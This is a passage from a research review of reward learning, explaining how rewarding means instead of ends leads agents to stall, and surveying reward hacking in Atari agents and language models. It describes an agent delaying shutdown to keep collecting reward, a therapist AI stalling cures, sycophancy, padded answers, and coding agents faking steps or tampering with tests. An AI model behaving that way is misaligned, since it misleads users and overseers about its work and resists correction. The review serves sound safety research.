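In more recent work with human choices, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that training people to judge by partial return had failed to improve the learned rewards because the data lacked comparisons between finished and unfinished drives. They added 50 such comparisons, labelled by a simulated judge, to datasets of about 470 human choices, and the learner succeeded more often at every dataset size. These comparisons help because an unwanted constant is added to the total twice in a drive that finishes in two steps but three times in one that continues for three, so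 the choice between them contains information about the constant.

The same learner did well without the extra comparisons when it used choices from people trained to judge by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think it may have learned an advantage function, but they did not test this.

### One set of choices, two learned rewards

A short derivation connects the two results. It appears in neither paper but follows from their formulas. Suppose people compare two actions in the same state s, each action has a certain result, and people look ahead correctly. With rewards attached to states, the advantage of an action is

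A(s, a) = r(s) − ρ + V(next state) − V(s)

Only V(next state) depends on the action. The other terms cancel when people compare two actions, a and a′, which leaves

A(s, a) − A(s, a′) = V(state after a) − V(state after a′)

A learner can therefore predict these choices equally well by scoring each action by its advantage or by the value of the state it leads to. It can add any number b(s), which may vary by state, to the scores of all actions in state s without changing its predictions. Adding b(s) = V(s) + ρ − r(s) to the advantage gives the value of the next state.

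In the three-state example, with the same numbers as before, moving on from the instrumental state has a value of 18.9 and an advantage of 0, while staying there has a value of 16.8 and an advantage of −2.1. The difference is 2.1 either way, so both sets of scores predict the same choices. But an agent rewarded with the values stays, while an agent rewarded with the advantages moves on. A reward model's success in predicting such choices is therefore no evidence that its rewards are safe to maximise.

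The reward the learner finds depends partly on what the reward model can represent. Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 2 assumes a model that scores states, so it must give a state the same score wherever the agent came from. It can fit the choices only if its scores equal the states' values plus a constant. Knox and colleagues' model scores each action in a given state, so it can represent advantage.

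Longer stretches help a model that scores actions. The total for a two-step stretch includes b for the middle state. Two stretches from the same start often pass through different middle states, so people's choices would reveal any difference in b between those states. This usually leaves only one constant undetermined, the one that matters in tasks that end.

Comparisons from different starting states can also settle the question, but the answer depends on what people judge. If they judge the decision itself, they rate the best move in a lost chess position as highly as the best move in a winning one, and the learner recovers advantage plus a constant. People who judge the player's prospects instead prefer the winning position, so the learned scores include that position's value.

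| Learned reward | Task that never ends | Task that ends |
|---|---|---|
| Exact advantage | Best policies unchanged | Best policies unchanged |
| Advantage plus a constant | Best policies unchanged | Agent may never finish, or may finish too soon |
| Value | Agent may stay at a means forever | Agent may never finish |

Some methods avoid adding up learned scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe contrastive preference learning, which uses the regret formula to learn a policy directly from people's choices. *SP3O* also uses no reward model. If an agent only compares the scores of actions in its current state, an unknown b(s) does no harm because it is the same for every action.

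### Atari agents that stopped short

Marklund and colleagues take their real examples of conflation from Atari games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained on nine games without seeing the score. A reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons per game between clips about 1.7 seconds long, and it normally kept learning as the agent improved. The researchers also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents' predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed, and they did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback.

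In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely because the reward model had learned to reward states from which it predicted later success. The case roughly fits their two conditions. The agent can rarely collect the high reward, because it cannot keep taking the same key, but it can often visit a valuable state with little reward of its own, because it can stay on the ladder without scoring.

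However, human foresight probably did not cause this error. The frozen models apparently learned from a simulated judge that compared clips by the game's own rewards and did not look ahead. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing in the learned rewards. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, quotes a description in which the model "rewards too early" a move that seems to lead to the key. A clip of the agent taking the key also shows its approach, so a reward model can easily credit both. The agent is still rewarded for a means, but better assumptions about human foresight would not have prevented the error.

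The error in Private Eye is partly of a different kind. The agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Standing under the window is a means to catching the suspect, but a missed jump is a failure that looks like success. Marklund and colleagues therefore treat rewarding near misses as separate from conflation. The reward model for Hero similarly rewarded shots that narrowly missed a spider. More examples of near misses would help a reward model recognise them, but would not teach it to separate means from ends.

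The runs with human judges provide better evidence about foresight. Ibarz and colleagues told the judges to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but the judges still tended to reward apparent progress. They preferred clips where the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, and this created "reward pits" where agents repeated useless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

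Human feedback produced clearly worse play than simulated feedback in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. It produced better play in Beamrider, where the researchers think the judges' attention to progress probably helped. Results were similar in most of the other games. The evidence is limited because the researchers compared the human-trained reward models with the true scores on only one run per game. Labelling mistakes contributed to the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge. So did the judges' dislike of deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, because it made the agent passive.

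*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes an earlier Pong agent, from work in 2017, that learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. This fits both conditions, since winning a point ends the rally, while the agent can keep returning the ball indefinitely. The same review mentions agents in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist that repeated a loop of actions to collect small rewards. Those agents trained on the games' own scores, so their loops show that an agent can settle for less reward than it could get, even when the reward is correct.

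Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With continuing feedback, the judge could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared. This is a good remedy for badly timed rewards, but it may not be enough when people judge clips by what they expect to happen next, because the learner in Theorem 2 still learns value even with unlimited comparisons. But a person who has watched an agent stand on a ladder for an hour might stop expecting it to reach the key, and so stop preferring clips of it on the ladder.

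### The therapist and the agent that stays on

Marklund and colleagues also give two hypothetical examples. One is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel driven to repeat actions such as washing their hands. Therapists often start by asking patients to resist the urge for perhaps a minute, then gradually lengthen the time. A reward model that learns from comparisons of professional transcripts might reward these short successes. The AI could then repeat them forever without curing the patient, because a cured patient would no longer need the AI and the rewards would stop.

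How often the AI can collect the reward for a cure depends on how quickly another patient arrives. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for each session with a short success and 20 for a cure, which takes ten sessions. Curing a patient then earns 30 in total, while stalling earns 1 per session. If a new patient arrives immediately, curing earns 3 per session and the AI has no reason to stall. If the AI has to wait longer than the length of 20 sessions after each cure, stalling earns more reward. With only one patient, stalling also earns more eventually, provided the patient keeps coming.

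The example fits the other condition if the AI can keep repeating short exercises that have little benefit in themselves. They take up the patient's time and cause discomfort, and they are valuable only while they could still lead to a cure. The proxy must also fail to detect that treatment has stalled. A reward model that scores one session at a time would have this weakness, but one that compares whole courses of treatment could learn to favour those that end in recovery. Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning provider would correct the behaviour once it noticed, but they worry that the AI would then find another means to repeat.

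Marklund and colleagues' other example concerns shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and therefore value the steps it takes towards shutting down, such as saving its work. If the reward model rewards those steps, the agent may stay on to collect more of that reward. This mechanism differs from the usual argument, which is that an AI system may resist being switched off because staying on is a means to achieving most goals.

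This example fits the condition about rare rewards if shutting down is rewarded only once. If the reward function instead gives a high reward for every moment the agent is switched off, the agent can collect the terminal reward indefinitely by shutting down, so it has no reason to delay, even if the proxy also rewards the preparations. But if training episodes end at shutdown, designers would have to add these switched-off moments.

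The agent must also be able to repeat a preparatory step or remain in a preparatory stage. It could save a file, change it and save it again, but it could surrender its only password just once. If the proxy rewards being nearly ready to shut down, the agent can wait in that state. How much harm this does depends on why people wanted to shut the agent down. An idle program may waste a little electricity, while one that is damaging other systems could do far more harm in the same time.

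## Step-by-step rewards and chat training in language models

The therapist that never finishes a treatment and the agent that puts off shutting down both collect reward over many steps. Ordinary chatbot training offers little opportunity for this, because in standard RLHF the reward model gives each whole reply a single score that doesn't depend on what would happen later in the conversation.

### One reply, one score

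In reinforcement learning terms, the conversation so far is the state and the next reply is the action. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar models trained them as if the task ended after every reply, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it receives no reward until the last token.

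If the scores are rewards, this choice is hard to justify, because a conversation has many turns and a policy is normally judged by the sum of its rewards. The comparisons don't help developers choose a discount factor either. When each stretch of behaviour is a single reply, the partial-return formula gives the same learned reward for any discount factor, although the factor can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues observe that both difficulties disappear, with no change to the code, if people judge by regret. The scores are then advantages, so the highest-scoring reply is the best one and the discount factor makes no difference.

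In one-reply training, treating people's judgments as rewards does little harm whether they judge replies by value or by advantage, because the two differ only by a number shared by all replies to the same prompt. This assumes that people correctly predict the rest of the conversation. Other errors in the reward model remain, such as higher scores for flattering or longer replies.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday but gives no budget. A plan has a 50% chance of suiting her if the chatbot guesses, and a 90% chance if it asks about the budget first. Each question tries her patience, which counts as a loss of 0.1, and a second question would reveal nothing useful.

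| Reply | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First turn: ask about the budget | 0.8 | 0 |
| First turn: guess and give a plan | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Second turn: give the plan | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second turn: ask another question | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Training on single replies teaches the chatbot to ask once and then give the plan, whichever column supplies the scores. If the scores are added up over a ten-turn conversation, the value column instead favors asking nine questions before giving the plan, which earns 8.1, compared with 1.7 for asking once. The advantage column still favors asking once, which earns 0, compared with −0.8 for asking nine questions.

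One-reply training has a different weakness if people judge only the reply in front of them. A plan looks more helpful than a question, so they may prefer a plan based on a guess, and the chatbot never learns to ask. Developers can correct this with rewards that cover later turns, but then they have to be careful about what they add up. Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret formula to learn a reward for whole conversations, but the fitting procedure would have to re-estimate the advantage function every time it adjusted the reward.

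### Rewards over a whole conversation

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn training, describes a method called REFUEL, which trains a model to predict the total reward from a given reply onwards. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model tuned on single turns, which suggests that ignoring later turns hurts performance. REFUEL's predictions are values, so they are a sound basis for choosing between replies at one point in a conversation, as long as nobody adds them up across turns.

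Developers can also reward individual turns directly. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) distinguishes three schemes: a reward for the final answer only, a single reward at the end that includes credit for earlier turns, and a separate reward at each turn. The last two give every conversation the same total, so moving a bonus for asking questions to the end of the conversation doesn't make the bonus safer.

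*MICA* (2026) trains a model for emotional support, a task close to the therapist example. For each turn, it combines the immediate reward with the return from that turn to the end of the conversation. Whether this is safe depends on what the turn rewards measure. Adding them up is right if they measure relief the user has actually gained, but if they measure signs that relief is coming, a longer conversation can earn more reward without helping the user more.

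The reward in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) explicitly includes value. Each question a chatbot asks earns credit for the information it obtains, plus a "lookahead value" for what the question makes possible later. Adding these scores across turns could reward endless questioning, as the holiday example shows. But the paper presents them as a way to distinguish between candidate questions, and a question that obtains nothing scores the average lookahead value at that point minus a penalty. If training compares only questions asked at the same point, the value they share cancels out, as it does in one-reply training.

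### Correctness, value and progress

The same choice arises within a single answer, because a solution to a hard problem has many steps. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer, while a process reward model scores the reasoning that leads to it (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*). Developers use process reward models to choose between a language model's solutions and to provide reward in training.

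Process reward models differ in what their scores mean. For the PRM800K dataset, people judged whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct. This is expensive, so other developers have a language model finish a partial solution many times and score the latest step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. That share estimates the chance of success from that point, which is a value in the reinforcement learning sense. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

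Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that the reward for a step should be its advantage, the change it makes to the chance of success. They begin with search, where a program extends several partial solutions at once but can keep only some. Suppose the latest step in one partial solution lowers its chance of success from 60% to 55%, while the latest step in another raises its chance from 30% to 50%. Ranking by value, the current chance of success, favours the first, although its latest step was a mistake. Setlur and colleagues add a weighted measure of progress to the value. With a weight of 1, the scores are 0.50 and 0.70, so the program explores the second solution.

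Rewarding each step by its value, meaning the chance of success from that point, causes more trouble when the rewards are summed over all the steps. Suppose a problem starts with a 40% chance of success. One answer restates the question (still 40%), sets up the right equation (70%) and solves it (100%), for a total reward of 2.1. Another restates the question ten times (40% each time) and then gives a wrong answer (0%), yet it earns a higher total of 4.0.

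| Answer | Total value | Total progress |
|---|---|---|
| Restates once, then solves | 0.4 + 0.7 + 1 = 2.1 | 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Restates ten times, then fails | 10 × 0.4 + 0 = 4.0 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |

Total progress equals the final result (1 or 0) minus the starting chance of success. The intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so padding an answer does not increase the total.

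Setlur and colleagues saw a related failure when they rewarded value instead of progress during training. The model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often reached a wrong result. Asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 could form, it restated the question, wrote the right formula and gave 104,005 instead of 12,650.

This is the most direct evidence that rewarding value can mislead a language model, but the mechanism differs from that of the three-state example. In that example, the reward made staying at the means the best policy, whereas here a correct answer would still have earned more. Setlur and colleagues note that rewarding value and rewarding progress would lead to identical updates if training covered every possible step at each point. In practice, training covers only a small sample of steps, and the model kept earning a positive reward for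 restating the problem and never found the better solution.

Progress also depends on the model that finishes the solution, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. If a model serves as its own prover, progress rewards add nothing to the outcome reward, because standard algorithms already estimate the model's own advantages. A very strong prover is no better, because it succeeds from almost any point, so hardly any step changes its chances.

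They therefore use moderately strong provers, such as one that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. If a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another, four attempts raise the chances to 34% and 76%, which makes the difference between the steps much clearer. With 32 attempts, the chances are 97% and almost 100%, so the difference nearly vanishes.

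In tests on mathematical problems with Google's Gemma models, search guided by progress was more than 8% more accurate than picking the best complete answer with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% and reached a given accuracy with about a sixth of the data. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover both for itself and for the 9-billion-parameter model. Earlier process rewards based on value had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. The gains support rewarding progress, but part of them probably comes from using a separate prover, and the model also always received the outcome reward.

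### Adding up correct steps

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a language model maximises the sum of its step scores. They trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematical problems. With the usual sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

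In one of their examples, an answer began with three steps of thinking about the problem, followed by six steps of solving it, some of them wrong. The thinking steps scored well and the wrong steps scored badly. Training on the sum of these scores made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, and the model ended up thinking about problems without solving them.

Their remedy, called PURE, scores an answer by its worst step. Every step up to the worst one receives that step's score, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, they use a weighting that approximates this. In the same example, PURE made every step less likely, with the largest reduction at the first mistake. It also stops a long answer from earning more than a short one simply by having more good steps.

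Training then stayed stable for over 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as training on final answers, in about 30% of the time that method took. The table gives average scores over five mathematics tests. In the mixed runs, the model could also earn a reward for a correct final answer on a tenth of the problems.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores and 10% final answers |
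|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The best result, 53.3%, is high largely because of one test. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the mixed run scored 82.5% and the other two runs scored 60.0%. On the remaining four tests, all three runs averaged between 45% and 46%. The mixture also scored highest with the other two models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so it probably does help, but by less than one would infer from the 53.3% alone.

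Cheng and colleagues describe three hacks. In the first, the model thought without solving the problem. In the second, it put its whole answer into one enormous step, because the researchers' method of comparing answers penalised those with more steps. In the third, it wrote something irrelevant, such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores with no information about whether a solution would follow.

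The third hack appeared even with PURE, at about training step 270, whenever step scores were the only reward. Scoring by the worst step may encourage it, since leaving out a step can never lower the lowest score among the others. Rewarding some final answers as well prevented the hack, but training on the sum of step scores collapsed at training step 25 with or without those rewards.

### Is this the same error?

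PURE's scores measure whether a step is correct, not its value (the chance of success after it), so summing them is not conflation in the strict sense. The two measures often differ, since a false start that the solver later corrects is wrong but may leave the chance of success high, and a true but irrelevant remark is correct but leaves that chance unchanged. The human labels may reflect some foresight, though nobody has measured how much. Setlur and colleagues describe them as favouring correct steps over both incorrect and irrelevant ones, and a step's relevance depends on where it leads.

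The error is the same in a looser sense, because the sum rewards a correct step for its own sake when the step matters only for helping to reach a right answer. This also resembles the three-state example, since a model can keep writing thinking steps until it reaches the length limit but can finish an answer only once. Summing exact values would create the same incentive to add steps, while summing exact progress would not. The collapse is therefore good evidence that summing positive scores for means is dangerous, whatever the scores measure, but it is not evidence that the human labels contained value.

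Removing the reward for padding would not be enough either. If a correct step earned 0 and a wrong one lost points, much as advantage gives 0 to the best action, extra steps would earn nothing. But an empty answer would also get 0, the highest possible total. Under progress rewards, a model that starts with a 40% chance of solving a problem loses 0.4 points by giving up. Correctness scores don't include this penalty, which may be why a few rewards for final answers helped so much.

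### How developers reward long tasks

Most current training avoids the problem by leaving out intermediate rewards. Yang and colleagues report that language models typically receive one reward at the end of an answer, and that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1. That setting is harmless with a single reward, but it does not prevent rewards from accumulating once developers add more. According to the survey, each additional reward also gives a model something new to exploit.

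This policy is harder to follow when a task takes an AI agent dozens of tool calls, such as searches or database queries. In the most common training method, a model attempts a task several times and learns from the differences between the attempts. If all of them fail, it learns nothing from a reward for success. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tev* that all of eight attempts fail 66% of the time when the model's chance of success on each attempt is 5%, and 92% of the time when it is 1%.

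Some developers respond by rewarding the tool calls. *SpeechGym* (2026), an environment for training voice agents, adds 0.1 for every successful call and subtracts 0.1 for every failed one. If completing the task is worth 1, ten pointless but successful calls earn about as much. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) also gives 0.1 per call, but it caps the total from calls at 1 and adds a separate reward of 1 for success or −1 for failure. A failed attempt therefore earns at most 0 overall and can never score higher than a successful one, though a model can still gain by adding unnecessary calls to a successful attempt.

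*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit, so it deducts 0.3 for going in circles. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward when its critiques of answers resembled human critiques. It learned to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

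Tool calls can multiply even when the reward gives no credit for making them. In one experiment, *ASTRA* (2026) rewarded an agent for the share of sub-tasks it solved. The reward had no penalty for calls, so the agent made more and more of them until training collapsed. A reward that balanced sub-tasks solved against calls made kept training stable. Under that reward, solving all four sub-tasks earns 1 with four calls and 0.5 with twelve.

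A model can do poorly with step rewards without exploiting them. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained airline customer-service agents and gave a reward of 0.3 for calls that only look something up. The larger of their two agents completed 54% of test tasks, compared with 68% for one rewarded only for success. They attribute about 70% of the gap to a lower learning rate. The agent did not make extra look-ups to collect the reward. In failed attempts, the penalty for failing outweighed the small bonus, so training discouraged look-ups that the task required. Look-ups were equally common in successful and failed attempts, so the researchers stopped rewarding them. With this and other corrections, the agent completed 69.5% of test tasks, only three more test conversations in 200 than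 with no step rewards.

Other recent methods reward the change a call produces instead of the call itself. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measure how easily a fixed copy of the original model could predict the right answer from what the agent has found so far. A call that halves the remaining gap earns about 0.69, and a redundant call earns nothing. The total of these rewards depends only on where the agent starts and ends. In their experiments, they also give earlier calls credit for later discoveries, since a search may only list the page that contains the answer. With this addition, the total no longer depends only on the start and end. Used alongside the outcome reward, the method raised one model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, from 7.2 to 35.6 and a larger model's from 8.4 to 42.6.

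| Method | Reward for intermediate work | Effect of one more useless call |
|---|---|---|
| *MUA-RL* (2025) | None | None |
| *SpeechGym* | 0.1 per successful call | Adds 0.1 if it succeeds |
| *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* | 0.1 per call, up to 1 | Adds 0.1 for the first ten calls |
| *ASTRA* | Sub-tasks solved, balanced against calls | Lowers the reward |
| Tao and colleagues | Change in how predictable the answer is | None, before sharing credit between calls |
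| Hu and colleagues | Change in verified progress | None |

Hu and colleagues build each task from a hidden, complete solution, so a program can check how much of the work is correct after every turn. The agent earns 0.25 times the change in this progress score, plus 1 for passing the final test. Unlike potential-based shaping, the method lets the agent keep its credit for progress when the task ends. The researchers chose to change the goal in this way because otherwise all failed attempts would earn the same total, and the agent would learn nothing from comparing them.

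Any success still earns 1.25 and any failure at most 0.25, but the reward can lead an agent to never finish a task. A cautious approach that always gets 80% of the way earns 0.2, while a bold one that succeeds one time in ten and otherwise ruins the work earns 0.125 on average. An agent choosing between the two learns to be cautious. Even so, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with the method raised its success rate on two sets of long computing tasks by 56% and 150%. These gains reflect both the new reward and 1,170 new training tasks.

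## How language models exploit errors in their rewards

Language models sometimes take useless steps or make useless tool calls when each one earns reward. They also pad their answers, flatter users and alter the tests that check their work. Researchers have classified these behaviours by what a model exploits, such as noise in the reward, a surface feature of good answers or a weakness in the scoring software. An error in the reward can lead to several exploits, and other errors can lead to the same ones, so identifying an exploit isn't enough to determine what was wrong with the reward.

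### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once people make it a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies all four to reward models for chatbots.

The regressional variant comes from noise. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happens to overrate it, so the highest-scoring answers tend to be overrated. If quality and noise are independent and both follow normal distributions, then

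expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

When the two variances are equal, quality rises on average half as fast as the score, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. In RLHF, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and at those lengths the extra text no longer helps.

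The causal variant arises when a measure is correlated with a goal but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. For example, including more information tends to make an answer longer. A policy that learns to write at length gets the reward without adding information, even if its answers don't exceed the lengths found in the training data.

In the adversarial variant, an agent with different goals manipulates the measure. In RLHF, this would be a policy that manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their findings might not hold for models that could.

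The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections have some force. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves explain that an adversary works by causing or worsening one of the other three effects, so the label identifies who is responsible but not how the measure fails. In the regressional case, noise alone weakens the link between a measure and a goal but doesn't make it collapse.

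Rewarding a means to an end can produce more than one kind of failure. In ordinary chess games, having a queen is correlated with winning. If a program prolongs a game forever to keep its queen, that is an extremal failure, because the data included no games of that kind. It is also a causal failure, because keeping the queen brings the program no closer to winning.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

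Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy is optimized more strongly for a high proxy score. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its "gold" scores as true quality and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies.

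The researchers optimised against each proxy using two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This decline is called overoptimisation.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which expresses how far the new policy's answers depart from the original model's. With d as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score:

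- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly it later declines. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving β therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers (d of about 2.4), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (d of about 3.2).

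Normally distributed noise can slow the rise in quality but can't reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Other kinds of noise can do more harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. They call the law weak when excessive optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

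Rare errors in a proxy can matter if they are large. Suppose a proxy measures quality exactly, except that it mistakenly gives one answer in a thousand a bonus of 10 standard deviations. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical answer. With 100 answers, the average advantage rises to about 2.3, but with 1,000 it falls to about 1.4, because the highest-scoring answer is more likely than not to have received the mistaken bonus.

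Limited data and imperfect proxies were enough to cause the decline in this experiment. Poor human foresight and careless judging could not have caused it, because the stand-in for people scored complete replies and the labels recorded its preferences exactly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. The experiment left out the further errors that real people make, since they sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

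More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, more optimisation gains nothing without more data. The limit on the gain grows roughly as the square root of log M, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

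The researchers tested this pattern with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results. They advise increasing K in step with the logarithm of the amount of data. A developer can use the bound to tell when further optimisation stops helping, but not how much damage it would do.

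### Squeezing human aims into a score

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), offers a broader explanation called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which has three parts. First, developers compress many human aims, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into a simple score, so different behaviours can earn the same reward. Training then pushes the policy towards behaviour that the score overrates. Finally, when developers keep updating the policy and its evaluator together, the two may end up with the same blind spots.

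The survey sorts exploits into four levels. At the feature level, a model exaggerates surface traits that correlate with high scores. Verbosity is the most common case. People find long, complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Wang and colleagues cite research that traced a large part of RLHF's measured gains to length. Models that score reasoning steps also score longer steps higher, even when the logic is the same.

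Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, belongs mainly to the same level. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model learns to favour agreement. In one test of twelve models, the larger ones were more sycophantic, which the survey attributes to their being better at inferring what a user believes. Some models even agree with a user's mistake despite having the correct knowledge.

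Controlling for length doesn't remove such biases. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models using 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one sound answer and one flawed one. Some flawed answers flattered the user, cited false authority or hid errors behind polished writing. In professional subjects, such as law, the two answers were almost equally long. The reward models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, and the largest model wasn't the most reliable. When the flawed answer differed only in lacking proper caveats, one model scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time.

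Representation-level exploits concern reasoning. A model may reach an answer by a shortcut and then write a plausible explanation unrelated to how it got the answer. A grader that checks only the final answer gives this the same score as honest reasoning. At the evaluator level, a model exploits the biases of whatever is judging it, and at the environment level, it interferes with the tests, logs or tools that its score depends on.

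Part of the hypothesis only redescribes misspecification. Every reward compresses, even a correct one. The true reward in chess gives 1 for every win, however different the games were, and loses nothing that matters to a player who only wants to win. Compression does harm only when it hides differences that matter to people, and a reward that hides them is misspecified by definition. Conflating instrumental with terminal goals fits the hypothesis badly, because it adds a distinction instead of hiding one. The true reward treats two unfinished chess positions alike, while the learned reward favours the position with the queen.

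The hypothesis predicts that richer evaluators should be harder to exploit and that stronger optimisation against a fixed evaluator should eventually lower quality. Gao and colleagues' results support both predictions. Evidence about evaluators that developers keep updating is less clear. Wang and colleagues cite work in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation but helped less each time, which may reflect shared blind spots or ordinary diminishing returns. In the Atari experiments, however, continuing feedback prevented lasting hacks.

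The survey also predicts that models will move from exploiting surface features to exploiting the environment as they become more capable. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, but they compared only those two sizes. The order of the levels may also depend partly on what a model can access, since a chatbot without tools has no test files to change.

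### Classifying what agents do

Agents that write code and run programs have many more ways to earn undeserved credit. Four research groups published classifications of these exploits in 2026, and their figures measure very different things.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 records of programming work for testing reward hack detectors. An AI model wrote the records on request, and software engineers checked them. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for ways to pass tests without solving the tasks. The researchers confirmed that 331 of the 1,860 tasks they started from (about 18%) could be hacked.

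*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic tasks without mentioning cheating and recorded what they did. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven existing datasets into one with 92,761 rows for testing detectors.

| Scheme | Categories | What the figures describe |
|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | 54, in 10 groups | 268 invented hacks and 249 harmless records |
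| Bercovich and colleagues | 11, which can overlap | 3,632 hacks by models that had instructions to hack |
| Thaman | 6 | Unprompted behaviour |
| Quan and colleagues | 6 | What earlier researchers chose to collect |

Only Thaman's figures give any idea of what agents do of their own accord. The most common exploit was skipping or faking required steps (31%), followed by using information the task was not meant to supply (24%). The other categories were tampering with the evaluation, satisfying a superficial check, tailoring work to the visible tests and disrupting the scoring.

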